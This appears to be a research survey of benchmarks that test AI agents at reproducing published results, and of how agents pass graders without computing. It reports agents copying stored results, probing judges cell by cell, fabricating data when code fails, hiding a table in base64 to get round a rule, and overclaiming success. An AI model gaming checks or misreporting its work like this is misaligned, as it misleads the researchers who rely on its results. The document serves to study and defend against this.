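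Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle, the best-known host of such competitions, limited how often competitors could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but the rounding did little to stop the attack. Attacking Artisan's judge would be easier because its feedback marks each correct cell, so the attacker needs no statistics.

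*The Ladder* introduces a method of the same name that releases a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so an attacker learns nothing from small differences. An equivalent judge for tables would report only whether a script matches more cells than the best earlier script.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested feedback this sparse on AI agents that develop machine learning models. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether its new model was the best so far. Across eight datasets, agents with this one bit of feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. An agent with an honest way to make progress may therefore need less detail than one would expect. But agents can improve a model gradually, through many small changes, while reproducing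 a table often depends on finding one specific omission. An agent told only that its latest attempt is no better than before learns little about where that omission is.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method called Thresholdout that resembles Artisan's feedback more closely. An analyst calculates a value on training data, and Thresholdout compares it with the value on hidden data. If the two are close, Thresholdout returns the analyst's own value, which confirms it and reveals nothing else. Artisan does the same when it returns 7,799,929. If the values are far apart, Thresholdout returns the hidden value with random noise added, and it stops responding after a fixed number of these noisy responses. Artisan reveals less about a wrong value because it returns only a mask, but it sets no separate limit on the number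 of wrong values. An agent can test every cell in the table with one submission, and can test them all again until it reaches its step or cost limit.

Dwork and colleagues also give a general way to measure leakage. If all the feedback fits into *k* bits, the analyst can receive at most 2^*k* different sequences of replies. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the guarantee for Blum and Hardt's method relies on the same kind of counting. Likewise, an agent that relies only on the judge's replies can end up with at most one final table per sequence of replies, so if *N* tables are equally likely, its chance of ending with the right one is at most 2^*k*/*N*.

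For the agents of Bertran and colleagues, 50 attempts with seven improvements allow about 14 million possible sequences of replies, or roughly 24 bits of information. A table of twenty one-digit cells contains about 66 bits, so an agent could not learn it from such replies except by extraordinary luck. Artisan's feedback can carry up to 20 bits per submission for the same table, one for each cell, so this argument does not rule out an agent learning the table from that feedback.

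Thresholdout's noise suits statistical estimates, which are uncertain anyway, but not a published table, whose numbers are fixed. A judge that sometimes rejected a correct cell at random would send the agent looking for errors that do not exist. Kaggle's approach to competitions looks more promising. It computes public scores on one part of the test set and the final ranking on another. A judge could likewise give feedback on half of the cells and check the rest without saying which are wrong. A script that computes the table should get both halves right, while an agent that guesses would have to find the second half without help. The agent would get weaker guidance, however, when its only mistake is in the cells without feedback.

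### Whether agents do this

Baek and Pradel do not report any agent that found a table's numbers by repeated guessing. They sampled 30 scripts that copied the expected results and sorted them by strategy, and none of the strategies was repeated guessing. In three of the 30, the agent worked out the masked results from the surrounding text of the paper, which is quicker than guessing. The sample is small, however. If guessing accounted for a tenth of all such scripts, a random sample of 30 would include no examples of it about 4% of the time.

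Agents have had little reason to guess while easier sources were available, but this could change as developers block those sources. Pressure to succeed also matters. Bertran and colleagues gave some of their agents direct access to the validation data used to score their models and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the model scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agent had never seen. Artisan doesn't tell agents to maximize a score at all costs, but an agent can finish successfully only if the judge accepts its script.

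The remaining defence is the method judge, which reads a script once its numbers match. It should reject a script that consists of typed-in numbers, whether the agent copied or guessed them. A script that runs the real experiment and then adds 2 to one cell, with a comment about a counting error, is harder to assess, because real repairs to research code can look exactly like that. The method judge reads only the script that matched, so it would not see the earlier submissions. Those would expose the trick, because the same cell would go from 47 to 46, 48, 45 and 49 while the rest of the script stayed the same.

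## How close must a regenerated number be to count?

A script can run the right experiment and still print 0.814 where the paper has 0.815. Whether this counts as a reproduction depends on the matching rule, and the choice of rule can greatly change a benchmark's results. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents attempt 100 machine learning papers each. The agent reproduced the chosen number in 73 of the 400 attempts. In another 76, it ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the permitted tolerance.

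### Exact equality

Baek and Pradel use the strictest rule. Artisan's output judge passes a script only if its numbers equal those in the target table. This still allows some variation, because papers print rounded numbers. A printed 0.815 can stand for any value between 0.8145 and 0.8155, and the masked table shows the agent how many decimals to give. Rounding hides most of the tiny differences in results between computers, except when a value is almost exactly on a rounding boundary. For example, 0.81449999 rounds to 0.814, but 0.81450001 rounds to 0.815.

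Exact equality fails when an experiment's results vary between runs, for instance because it measures running time or draws random samples. Baek and Pradel left such results out of their benchmark, excluding two papers, one entire table, and the varying parts of four other tables. They say Artisan "could not be applied to itself" because its language model's output varies. They suggest that a later version could allow a tolerance and run each script several times. Until then, Artisan's results provide little evidence about speed measurements or about training models from random starting points.

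Alizadeh and colleagues made a similar choice for SocSci-Repro-Bench, their benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. They ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones exactly every time. They dropped one question that gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38, and another that gave 3.73, 3.74 and 3.73. The rule makes it easier to attribute a wrong answer to the agent rather than the code, but it also removes results like the second, an F-statistic whose variation of 0.01 would be unlikely to matter to readers.

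Only 89 of the 221 tasks require a point estimate. In many others, the agent must determine, for example, which measure in a plot has the highest coefficient or whether an effect is significant. Small numerical differences rarely change these answers, so they need no tolerance, but they are easier to guess. Random guessing would get about half of the 29 yes-or-no questions right.

### A range based on three runs

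CORE-Bench allows for random variation. Siegel and colleagues accept an answer if it falls within a 95% *prediction interval* calculated from their three manual runs. This is a range that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, print the calculation as code. For *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the interval is:

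*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

The 1 under the square root allows for variation in the new run, and the 1/*n* for uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger with fewer runs. For three runs it is about 4.30.

Suppose three runs of a classifier give accuracies of 0.812, 0.815 and 0.818. The mean is 0.815 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so the margin is 4.30 × 0.003 × 1.155, or about 0.015. The grader would accept anything from 0.800 to 0.830.

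| Results of three runs | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| 0.812, 0.815, 0.818 | 0.800 to 0.830 |
| 2.32, 2.34, 2.38 | 2.19 to 2.50 |
| 3.73, 3.74, 3.73 | 3.70 to 3.76 |
| 0.815, 0.815, 0.815 | 0.815 only |

The ranges are wide because three runs give little information about how much a result varies. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow the first range to between 0.808 and 0.822, but would take more than three times as long. The width matters when a paper compares methods with similar scores. If the new method scores 0.815 and the old one 0.805, an agent that ran the old one by mistake would pass with three runs.

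For very noisy results, the interval is too wide to be useful. Siegel and colleagues rejected one artifact that gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. Even if a third run had given the midpoint of those two values, the interval would have stretched from about −0.29 to 1.50, so every possible probability would have passed. They therefore selected artifacts with low variance, and only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary.

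For the other questions, the interval is too strict. Three identical results have a standard deviation of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. An agent that runs the code with a newer library might get 0.8150000000000001, and the grader would mark it wrong.

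### Errors in CORE-Bench's grading

Nadgir and colleagues checked the 45 test tasks at CORE-Bench's hard level by examining the logs of capable agents. Besides tasks that agents could answer through shortcuts, they found 15 with errors. In seven of these, the grading did not allow for floating-point differences, rounding or a second correct answer. For example, one accuracy appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure. The agent reported the number in the file, but the answer key had the one in the figure. In another task, the question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key gave the lowest. The remaining errors were unclear questions and tasks that nobody could solve, such as one that needed a dataset from a dead link.

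When agents were weak, it was hard to notice that graders were rejecting correct answers. The agents of 2024 often got stuck installing software, so they rarely reached a correct answer that a grader could reject. An overly strict rule does more damage as agents improve, because grading errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

The review also covered a companion set of tasks from other fields and found a question whose answer changes from run to run. It asks which line in a plot is highest at a given point, and three manual runs had agreed on the answer. When several agents failed the task without any apparent mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and got a different answer. If one answer comes up 80% of the time, three runs will all give it about half the time, so they can easily miss the variation. SocSci-Repro-Bench also relies on three runs, so it could contain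 similar questions.

Other answers are stable only under certain conditions. One script sets its random seed, which determines its "random" draws, at the very beginning, so an agent that reran only the relevant calculation got different draws and a different p-value. Another answer changed between Python 3.6 and Python 3.12. Repeating the original run on the same machine would not reveal either problem.

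For version 1.1, Nadgir and colleagues removed or corrected the faulty tasks and made the grading more lenient:

- They widened the interval at both ends by the default tolerance of NumPy, a numerical library. For a value of 0.815, this is about 0.000008.
- They accepted an unrounded answer when the key was rounded.
- They accepted "True" and "False" whether the agent gave them as text or as logical values.
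- They accepted several answers to a few questions whose output supported more than one.

The widened interval and the rounding rule fix clear mistakes without accepting many wrong answers. Accepting several answers to one question is more doubtful. For one question about a statistical test, the output contained three different p-values, and the new grader accepts any of them. A clearer question would have tested whether the agent could find the right one. Overall, the repairs seem to have worked, since the researchers attributed only two of the 56 version 1.1 failures they analyzed to precision or rounding.

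CORE-Bench's rule works only if someone has already run the code, which is rarely true of a new paper. Nadgir and colleagues used a rule without this requirement in their study of people working with and without an agent. The person or agent rounds the regenerated number to the paper's precision and compares it with the reported number. If the numbers differ, the person or agent runs the experiment twice more and calculates a prediction interval from their own results.

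The written instruction is then to check whether the regenerated value falls within this interval. It always will, because no number in a set of three can be more than about 1.16 standard deviations from their mean, and the interval extends almost five. The test makes sense only if it checks the *published* value instead. Even then, a script with erratic results gets a wide interval and passes more easily than a consistent one.

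### Percentages, signs and standard errors

A grader can also record how far off each number is instead of only passing or failing it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* for replications of 48 social science papers. Their agents receive the original data and a description of the methods, but write their own code. The researchers round each result to the original paper's precision and compare the tables cell by cell. A number within 2% of the original gets an A, one within 20% a B, within 40% a C and within 60% a D. Anything further off, or with the wrong sign, gets an E, and a missing number gets an F.

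Percentages treat small numbers harshly. Baek and Pradel found several papers with rounding errors, and three of them would receive three different grades on this scale:

| Number in the paper | Number from the artifact | Difference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.3 | 66.4 | 0.15% | A |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 17% | B |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 25% | C |

In each case, the numbers differ by one unit in the last printed digit. A tolerance of one such unit would count all three as matches. Requiring exact equality would flag them, which is useful to someone looking for errors in the paper. Kohler and colleagues found that many of the largest differences came from scaling, for example when a paper reports dollars and the data are in cents. An otherwise correct coefficient is then off by a factor of 100 and gets an E.

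The researchers also check whether each regression coefficient has the right sign. The sign matters to a reader who wants to know whether a policy helped or harmed, but it is far too loose as a matching rule, because an agent that always answered "positive" would have been right 68% of the time.

Their third measure divides the difference between the two coefficients by the original's standard error, with 1.96 as the threshold. If a paper reports an effect of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.08, any result from about 0.02 to 0.34 is close enough, including 0.05, which would get an E on the percentage scale. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from one sample of people to another. An agent that reruns the original code uses the same sample, so the threshold is much too generous. The threshold makes more sense for Kohler and colleagues, whose agents have to fill gaps in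 the description with their own choices, but even there, meeting it does not justify a discrepancy.

They also had two agents replicate 20 of the papers three times each. For more than 80% of tables, the grade changed by at most one level between runs. Yet in 25–32% of comparisons between individual coefficients, the two values differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. Broad grades can therefore look stable while the underlying numbers vary considerably. This variation comes from the agent, which writes different code each time. If a grader calculated a prediction interval from such runs, it would accept a wider range of numbers from an inconsistent agent.

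### A target fixed in advance

A grader who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can choose, even unintentionally, one that gives the verdict they prefer. Salunkhe and colleagues prevent this in RECLAIM by fixing one target per paper before any agent runs. They choose the experiment that needs the least compute but still supports the paper's main claim, and record its settings, the metric, the published value and what a run must achieve to pass. For SharpZO, a method for tuning the prompts of models that handle images and text, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. An agent passes if it gets that accuracy, within the tolerance, from an experiment it ran itself. Because the target is fixed, the agent can't run several experiments and pick whichever matches a number in the paper.

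It is unclear why the 76 faithful runs outside tolerance missed, because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the agents' mistakes from variation caused by random seeds and hardware. Counting all 76 as successes would raise the reproduction rate from 18% to 37%, but some of them probably contain real mistakes.

Randomness in training may explain some of the misses. Agents missed in 37 of 132 attempts on papers for which they had to train the model, compared with 24 of 136 on papers with a released trained model. Training usually involves random starting values and a random order of examples, so more misses are expected when the agent has to train. But training also gives the agent more settings to get wrong, which would produce the same pattern. And the 24 misses with released models cannot come from randomness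 in training, because the agents did not need to train anything.

Repeating the runs would help distinguish these explanations. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so many agents could have repeated a finished experiment twice with new seeds. Suppose an agent gets 78.1% for SharpZO, which is outside the tolerance. If the repeats give 77.6% and 79.9%, chance could plausibly explain the miss. If they give 78.0% and 78.2%, the cause is probably not the seed but more likely the agent's setup, the hardware or the paper itself.

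## How do agents get the right numbers without computing them?

An agent that copies a table can find its numbers in several places. Baek and Pradel sorted their sample of 30 copied-results scripts by how the agent got the results:

| How the agent got the numbers | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Copied checked-in results from the artifact | 12 |
| Copied output saved in the artifact's Jupyter notebooks | 7 |
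| Converted the paper's PDF to text and copied the table | 7 |
| Worked out the numbers from the text around the table | 3 |
| Searched for a preprint of the paper and downloaded it | 1 |

Agents took the numbers from the artifact in 19 cases and from the paper in 11. The sample shows which sources agents use, but not how often any one agent uses them, because it mixes scripts from development and evaluation.

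### Copying from the artifact and the paper

An agent can get the right numbers by copying results already checked into the paper's artifact. In a run on Table 1 of the Unimocg paper, the agent wrote that "the artifact already includes the aggregated fingerprint summary" and copied that summary file. It then said it would create the required script "by copying the precomputed summary", wrote the script and printed the phrase that signals completion.

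Copying saved output from a notebook is almost as easy. The authors' code did produce those numbers at some point, so someone who saw only the table would see nothing wrong with them.

An agent that copies from the paper usually converts the PDF to text and searches for the table, which is unmasked in the PDF. It can also work out numbers from the surrounding text. If the text reports that a tool found 12 of 40 known bugs, the agent can enter 28 for the bugs the tool missed. Deleting the PDF from the agent's folder would not have stopped the agent that downloaded a preprint.

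### How often agents copy

Baek and Pradel also gave the 60 tables to three general coding agents, each with three language models. These agents had the paper and the artifact, but neither the masked table nor Artisan's judges. The following table shows how many of the scripts with matching numbers were copies:

| Agent | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 12 of 26 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 10 |
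| OpenHands | 4 of 16 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| SWE-agent | 4 of 7 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 |

Across all nine combinations, half of the 78 matching scripts (39) were copies. Counting only matches would have doubled these agents' success rate. SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini would have had nine successes, although it reproduced no tables.

Agents copied in only about 7% of all 540 attempts, but copies make up a much larger share of the matches because these agents rarely got a match by computing the numbers. This also helps explain why copies accounted for 14 of the 15 matches with GPT-5 mini, compared with 20 of 49 with the stronger GPT-5.1. Finding a results file and printing it takes far less skill than getting research software to run, so a weaker model can often copy a table that it cannot reproduce. DeepSeek's model copied less than this would suggest, but about two thirds of its scripts were missing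 or had syntax errors, so it seldom printed a table.

The general agents copied even though no judge had rejected their earlier attempts. Rejection may still encourage copying in Artisan, as the test without the format tool suggested.

Copying was much rarer in RECLAIM. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read each of the 400 runs and label its main outcome or failure. It labeled 9 of them as having repeated a number shipped with the authors' release. All 9 were among the 268 attempts on papers with released code, a rate of about 3%, even though the agents had the paper and knew which published value they were supposed to reach.

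The two rates are hard to compare. Each RECLAIM run gets only one label, so the count could miss a run that copied a number but had another, more obvious problem. The studies also used different models and papers. The rates may also differ because RECLAIM's agents end with a report in which they can say that the result did not reproduce. Only 128 of the 359 readable reports claimed success. The agents in Baek and Pradel's tests had to submit a script that produces the table, which left them no obvious way to report failure.

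### Questions that agents can answer without running the code

A benchmark's choice of questions can also make shortcuts possible. When Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs for CORE-Bench's hard level, they found that agents could easily get the answers to 20 of the 45 tasks from existing files. Four of these tasks also had one of the 15 errors described earlier, so 31 of the 45 had at least one problem. The researchers removed 16 of those 31 tasks and edited the other 15.

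An agent can find clues to the answer in the remaining files even without the output of a successful run. For example, one task is to give the label of the blue line in a plot. The plotting library Matplotlib assigns colours to lines in a fixed default order that starts with blue. An agent that knows this order can guess the label from the files without drawing the plot.

Another question is how many arguments about methods researchers made in defence of original studies that others had failed to replicate. The agent could get the number by counting the rows in a CSV file where `methodsCounter` is TRUE. This shortcut is easier to defend than the guess about the blue line, because the agent calculated its answer from the authors' data, and the authors' own script may do little more than count the same rows. But the benchmark is supposed to test whether an agent can get research code to run,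 and a correct answer here is no evidence of that. Nadgir and colleagues allowed some departures from the authors' code. They left a task unchanged if an agent calculated the answer correctly by running only the part it needed or writing its own short script.

Each of the 20 tasks had a shortcut, but an agent could still have run the code. The strongest agents apparently did not depend on the shortcuts. On the corrected benchmark, which also includes ten new tasks, the best agent answered everything correctly and the next four scored 97.4%.

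According to Nadgir and colleagues, these flaws went unnoticed at first because early agents usually got stuck installing software before they could take shortcuts. This is only part of the explanation, because counting rows in a CSV file requires no special packages, and GPT-5 mini copied tables that it could not reproduce. How people check results probably matters too. When an agent fails most tasks, its developers read the logs of the failures to find out what went wrong, and they have little reason to question the few correct answers. Once agents were getting nearly everything right, it made more sense to ask how they had found their answers.

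### Copying the wrong number

An agent can also look up a result instead of computing it and still get it wrong. One task on the corrected benchmark asks for a classifier's AUC, a measure of how well it separates two groups. When GPT-5.4 attempted the task in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, the data folder was empty because its links pointed to a directory that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired the links in the same scaffold, but GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted an AUC from a different experimental condition. The grader marked this wrong, but it would have accepted the right AUC copied from the same search.

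GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake on a task that asks which group in a medical study had the highest median on a measure of heart shape. It missed the relevant script, which was one folder deeper than it had looked. Instead, it took a group name from the text of a notebook about a different dataset. The run took eight messages. In two other scaffolds, the same model found the script, ran it and answered correctly, but needed 35 and 56 messages.

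In both runs, the agent reported something real that belonged to another experiment. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) call this misattribution in *Beyond fabrication*. To estimate how common it is in papers written by AI agents, they checked 256 numerical claims from 18 such papers against the files the agents had left behind. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

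These agents were writing new papers on open research problems, so the proportion could be quite different for agents that have a published table to match. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that every unsupported number was invented. A stricter rule against making up data would not help an agent that mixes up two log files, which needs better bookkeeping.

### Inventing numbers when the code fails

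Some agents do make up data. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to write the code from scratch and regenerate the results, which makes the task a replication. In several tasks, they saw the same three steps:

1. The agent writes plausible simulation code, but the code crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly.
2. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent fills the output files with values from a simplified formula, typed-in numbers or a curve that it fitted by hand.
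3. The files have the required format, so the fabrication is hard to notice from the files alone.

One of the tasks uses the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating the properties of many interacting quantum particles. The method first builds up the system in a warm-up stage and then sweeps back and forth across it to improve the result. An agent wrote code for both stages, but its sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced data for the figures calculated exponential decay curves from constants the agent had typed in, without using the simulation.

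For several important figures, the invented data was wrong by orders of magnitude. Unlike a copied number, an invented number will normally fail a comparison with the paper. Artisan's output judge would have rejected these curves if they had been a table. Invented data is more dangerous when nobody has a reference result, or when a grader checks only that the files exist and have the right columns.

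In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) count the runs with fabricated data, which Qiu and colleagues do not do. They propose a new research format, a structured folder containing a study's claims, code, settings, evidence and failed attempts. To test it, they had agents reproduce results from 15 machine learning papers. For each paper, one agent worked from this folder and another from the ordinary PDF and code. The prompts showed "[X]%" in place of the expected numbers.

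A judge found fabricated results in 3 of the 30 runs. Two of those agents had the PDF and code, and reported plausible values when they could not complete training. The third had the structured folder and reported identical accuracies for every configuration it was supposed to compare. Removing the numbers from the prompt did not stop agents from making up their own. The true rate may be higher than 10%, because identical accuracies are much easier to spot than numbers that vary believably.

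### Possible causes

Agents sometimes copy results that they could have reproduced. When Baek and Pradel removed Artisan's method judge but kept its output judge, the number of scripts that copied results rose from 2 to 21, and acceptable reproductions fell from 44 to 27. Artisan could evidently have reproduced many of the tables it copied. Agents often copy because a results file is the first thing they find that produces the right table, and they stop there if nothing rejects the script.

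Unclear instructions probably contribute, although none of these studies compared different wordings. When agents search the files for the target table, as Baek and Pradel's prompt tells them to, they can find the finished results as easily as the command that produces them. A script may also legitimately reuse the authors' code, so an agent could reasonably conclude that it may reuse their output too. The agent in the Unimocg run was open about what it did, which fits this reading. But ambiguity cannot explain the fabrication in PRBench, whose instructions explicitly prohibit hardcoded outputs.

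For those cases, Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of their instructions during long runs. In their explanation, after many rounds of writing and debugging code, the rule against hardcoding has less influence than the immediate need to produce a file in the right format. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the rule late in the run to see if fabrication became rarer. It also doesn't fit the agent that hid a table in base64, which mentioned the relevant instruction while getting around it.

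The evidence that time pressure leads agents to fabricate results is mixed. PRBench's tasks have time limits ranging from 13 minutes to six hours, and slow code is one of the problems that preceded fabrication. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two of the three agents that made up results had failed to complete their training. But another agent in that study used up its budget after three training attempts and did not fabricate results, so a shortage of resources does not always lead to fabrication.

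Agents often copy results even when they have plenty of time left. With GPT-5.1, mini-swe-agent ran out of steps in six runs but copied results in 12, so at least half of the copying runs did not run out of steps. Its average run took 14 minutes of the eight hours allowed. An agent may still act as if short of time, since models can learn during training to finish quickly, but none of these studies examined that.

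It is also unclear whether any of these agents meant to deceive anyone. The agent in the Unimocg run stated exactly what it was doing. The base64 case looks more like deliberate evasion, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behavior. Agents can also overestimate or underestimate their own success. In RECLAIM, MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, of which the audit confirmed at most 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the audit confirmed 27. Researchers could learn more by asking agents afterwards where their numbers came from, or by testing whether the agents copy less when they expect somebody to read the script.

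## Can copying be prevented before the agent starts?

An agent can only copy numbers it can find. Artisan masks the reported numbers in the target table, but they may still be in the artifact's stored outputs, in the paper, on the web or in the model's memory. A researcher can try to block each of these sources before the run starts, but an agent that isn't copying often needs the same material.

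### Stored outputs

At CORE-Bench's hard level, Siegel and colleagues delete the code's output, the most obvious source of numbers to copy. They also withhold the container recipe and the file that runs the experiment.

Their 2024 scores suggest that deleting the output made the tasks only slightly harder for honest agents. With GPT-4o, their agent solved 60% of tasks when it had the output of a successful run, 58% when it had to generate the output from a ready-made recipe, and 21% when it had neither. The large drop came from withholding the recipe. That makes the test more realistic but doesn't hide any answers, so somebody who only wants to prevent copying could leave the recipe in.

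Even so, Nadgir and colleagues found that agents could answer 20 of the 45 test tasks from the remaining files, because results do not all end up in one output folder. Finished documents and intermediate files may also contain values from an earlier run. Intermediate files are hard to delete because one script's output is often the next one's input. Other answers come straight from the data, which has to stay.

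For SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues had three research assistants go through all 54 packages by hand and remove result files (PDF, CSV, LaTeX or HTML) and preregistration documents, which set out researchers' planned analysis. This is reasonable for a benchmark, whose makers prepare each package once, but it is a lot to ask of a conference reviewer who has three new artifacts to check.

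Deleting too much also makes honest reproduction impossible. Half of Baek and Pradel's reference scripts start from stored raw results and could not run without them. When selecting papers for their benchmark, Baek and Pradel rejected two because the raw data was missing and they could not reproduce any table in time. Deleting stored raw data would create the same problem for other artifacts.

Some deletions have far fewer drawbacks. Jupyter can clear a notebook's saved output without changing the code, which would have removed the source for 7 of the 30 copying scripts that Baek and Pradel examined. This might also have helped honest agents, some of which wasted their steps trying to recreate outdated notebook output. Another option is to delete finished result files only in the fresh container where the judge runs the script. A script that prints a stored summary would then crash, although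 one with the numbers typed in would still run.

### The paper

Alizadeh and colleagues normally withhold the paper from their two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but they also repeated their tests with its PDF added to each package. Ten of the 221 tasks lack the necessary data or code, so the right answer is "No Data".

| Agent and tasks | Accuracy without the paper | Accuracy with the paper |
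|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all 221 tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% |
| Claude Code, ten impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% |
| Codex, all 221 tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Codex, ten impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% |

Each agent attempted every task three times. Claude Code gave wrong answers in 11 of its 30 attempts at the impossible tasks, where it tended to report the printed number. This has little effect on the overall score because the impossible tasks make up less than 5% of the benchmark.

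Some of the overall gain may also come from copying. Apart from the impossible tasks, the benchmark includes only results that match the published ones, so an agent can get full marks on those tasks by copying numbers from the PDF. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the paper helped Codex work out how the files fit together. The share of papers on which Codex failed to complete the work fell from 27.0% to 5.6%, but copying numbers could also have reduced these failures. A benchmark could include many more impossible tasks, because copying shows up as an error on them without anybody reading a log.

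The instructions also matter. In another test, the agents had the paper and a prompt encouraging them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, slightly better than with the paper and an ordinary prompt, so access to the paper alone seems to explain its errors.

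Withholding the paper can also deprive the agent of information it needs. For example, an agent with only the artifact's code would have had little reason to suspect that Table 5 in Zid and colleagues' paper needed adjusted p-values. A compromise is to give the agent the paper's methods without its results. This requires masking more than the target table, because the surrounding text can also reveal the numbers.

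### The web

An agent with web access can download the paper again, or find the authors' original files that still contain the results. Benchmarks have handled this differently. Alizadeh and colleagues turned off web search and downloads of outside files, but let agents install software packages. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents replicate machine learning papers by writing their own code, allowed browsing but banned the authors' own repository.

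CORE-Bench has loosened its restrictions on web access. In 2024, one agent looked for a paper's original package on CodeOcean, the site from which Siegel and colleagues had taken their tasks. It tried to create an account but could not view the site because its browser did not run JavaScript. Siegel and colleagues then blocked CodeOcean in the released version of their testing software. For version 1.1, Nadgir and colleagues gave all agents full web access, and one agent searched for a paper's reported result. A high score on version 1.1 is therefore weaker evidence that an agent ran the code, unless somebody also checks the logs, as Nadgir and colleagues did.

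The agent on CodeOcean was looking for the names of missing software requirements, which is a normal part of the work. It could have found both the requirements and the results on that site. Cutting off the internet would prevent such searches, but somebody would then have to install every library in advance, which is often the hardest part of running old research code.

A list of permitted sites is probably safer than a list of banned ones, because a ban has to cover every copy of the paper and its files, including preprints and copies of the repository under other names. If the artifact is on the machine before the run starts, the agent can be restricted to the servers that provide software packages.

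### The model's memory

A model may have been trained on the paper or its code. A researcher who uses the model cannot undo that, but can make the paper harder to recognize. For SocSci-Repro-Bench, the assistants removed titles, authors' names and similar clues from the packages. Claude Code then compared the packages with the papers and found more clues, including names in folder paths and links to personal repositories.

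Alizadeh and colleagues tested the anonymization by asking agents to identify each paper from its package. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for six of the 54 papers (11.1%). Codex never got all four right, and usually answered that it did not know. This shows that the anonymization mostly worked, but it is weaker evidence about what the models remember, since a model might recall a paper's results without being able to name the paper, or the reverse.

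Alizadeh and colleagues also removed identifying details from CORE-Bench's social science tasks. Claude Code's score fell from 100% to 88.9%, and Codex's fell from 100% to 76.5%. They conclude that the original scores partly reflect retrieved answers. This is plausible, but the edits could also have removed useful context or broken something. Codex failed to complete 16.7% of the anonymized tasks, compared with none before, which accounts for most of its drop. Claude Code's failures rose only to 1.2%, so nearly all of its losses were wrong answers.

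Another test compares papers published before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If agents relied heavily on memory, they should do worse on the later papers. Claude Code scored 93.3% on the earlier papers and 96.2% on the later ones, while Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Alizadeh and colleagues put the cutoffs at April 2025 for Claude Code's model and May 2024 for Codex's, but Kohler and colleagues give August 2025 for both. If the later date is right, some of the supposedly unseen papers could have been in the training data. Second, the group of later papers seems to be small. Claude Code's overall accuracy was 93.4%, almost the same as for the earlier papers, so if the two groups cover the whole benchmark, at most about 15 of the 221 tasks can come from later papers.

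Kohler and colleagues ran a similar test on five papers from before August 2025 and five from after it. They found no significant difference, but ten papers are too few to rule out anything except a very large effect.

### Giving the agent only the methods and the data

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler and colleagues go further than the other designs and withhold the paper, its code and its results all at once. They did this because agents in early versions of their system often copied results when they had access to them. Their pipeline separates the models that read the paper from the agents that do the analysis:

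1. A language model reads the full paper and writes a description of its methods. The description covers how the authors cleaned the data, which people or cases they included, and which variables they used in each regression. The model has instructions to leave out all findings, including whether an effect was positive or negative.
2. A model copies the results tables into a structured format, and the system blanks the values to make a template. Another model call picks out the data files, preferring the least processed version available.
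3. An agent receives the description, the templates and the data. It writes and runs a separate Python script for each table.
4. The system compares the new tables with the originals. Only then does another agent look at both sets of code to explain the differences.

The templates reveal less than Artisan's masked tables because they do not show how many digits a number has and they omit the stars that mark statistical significance. The agent also gets no feedback on which cells are correct, so it cannot keep changing its analysis until the numbers match. Copying the original code would be awkward even if an agent found it, because none of the 48 papers used Python as its main language.

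The isolation still has gaps. The original package and the PDF stay on the same machine, outside the agent's folder, and the agent is told not to open them. The prompt includes the paper's title, which could help a model recall the paper. The model that describes the methods is also told to include sample sizes, while the templates leave observation counts blank, so an agent may receive some of the answers it is supposed to compute. Observation counts make up about 12% of the cells in the original tables.

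A bigger problem is that withholding the code changes the task. One paper does not give the number that identifies members of the US Democratic Party in its data. The correct number is 200, but Claude Code assumed it was 100. GPT-5.4, working in the scaffold OpenCode, assumed 200 and got a better grade. Either agent could have found the number in the original script. Without the script, the result depended partly on a guess, and a wrong guess doesn't show whether the released files work.

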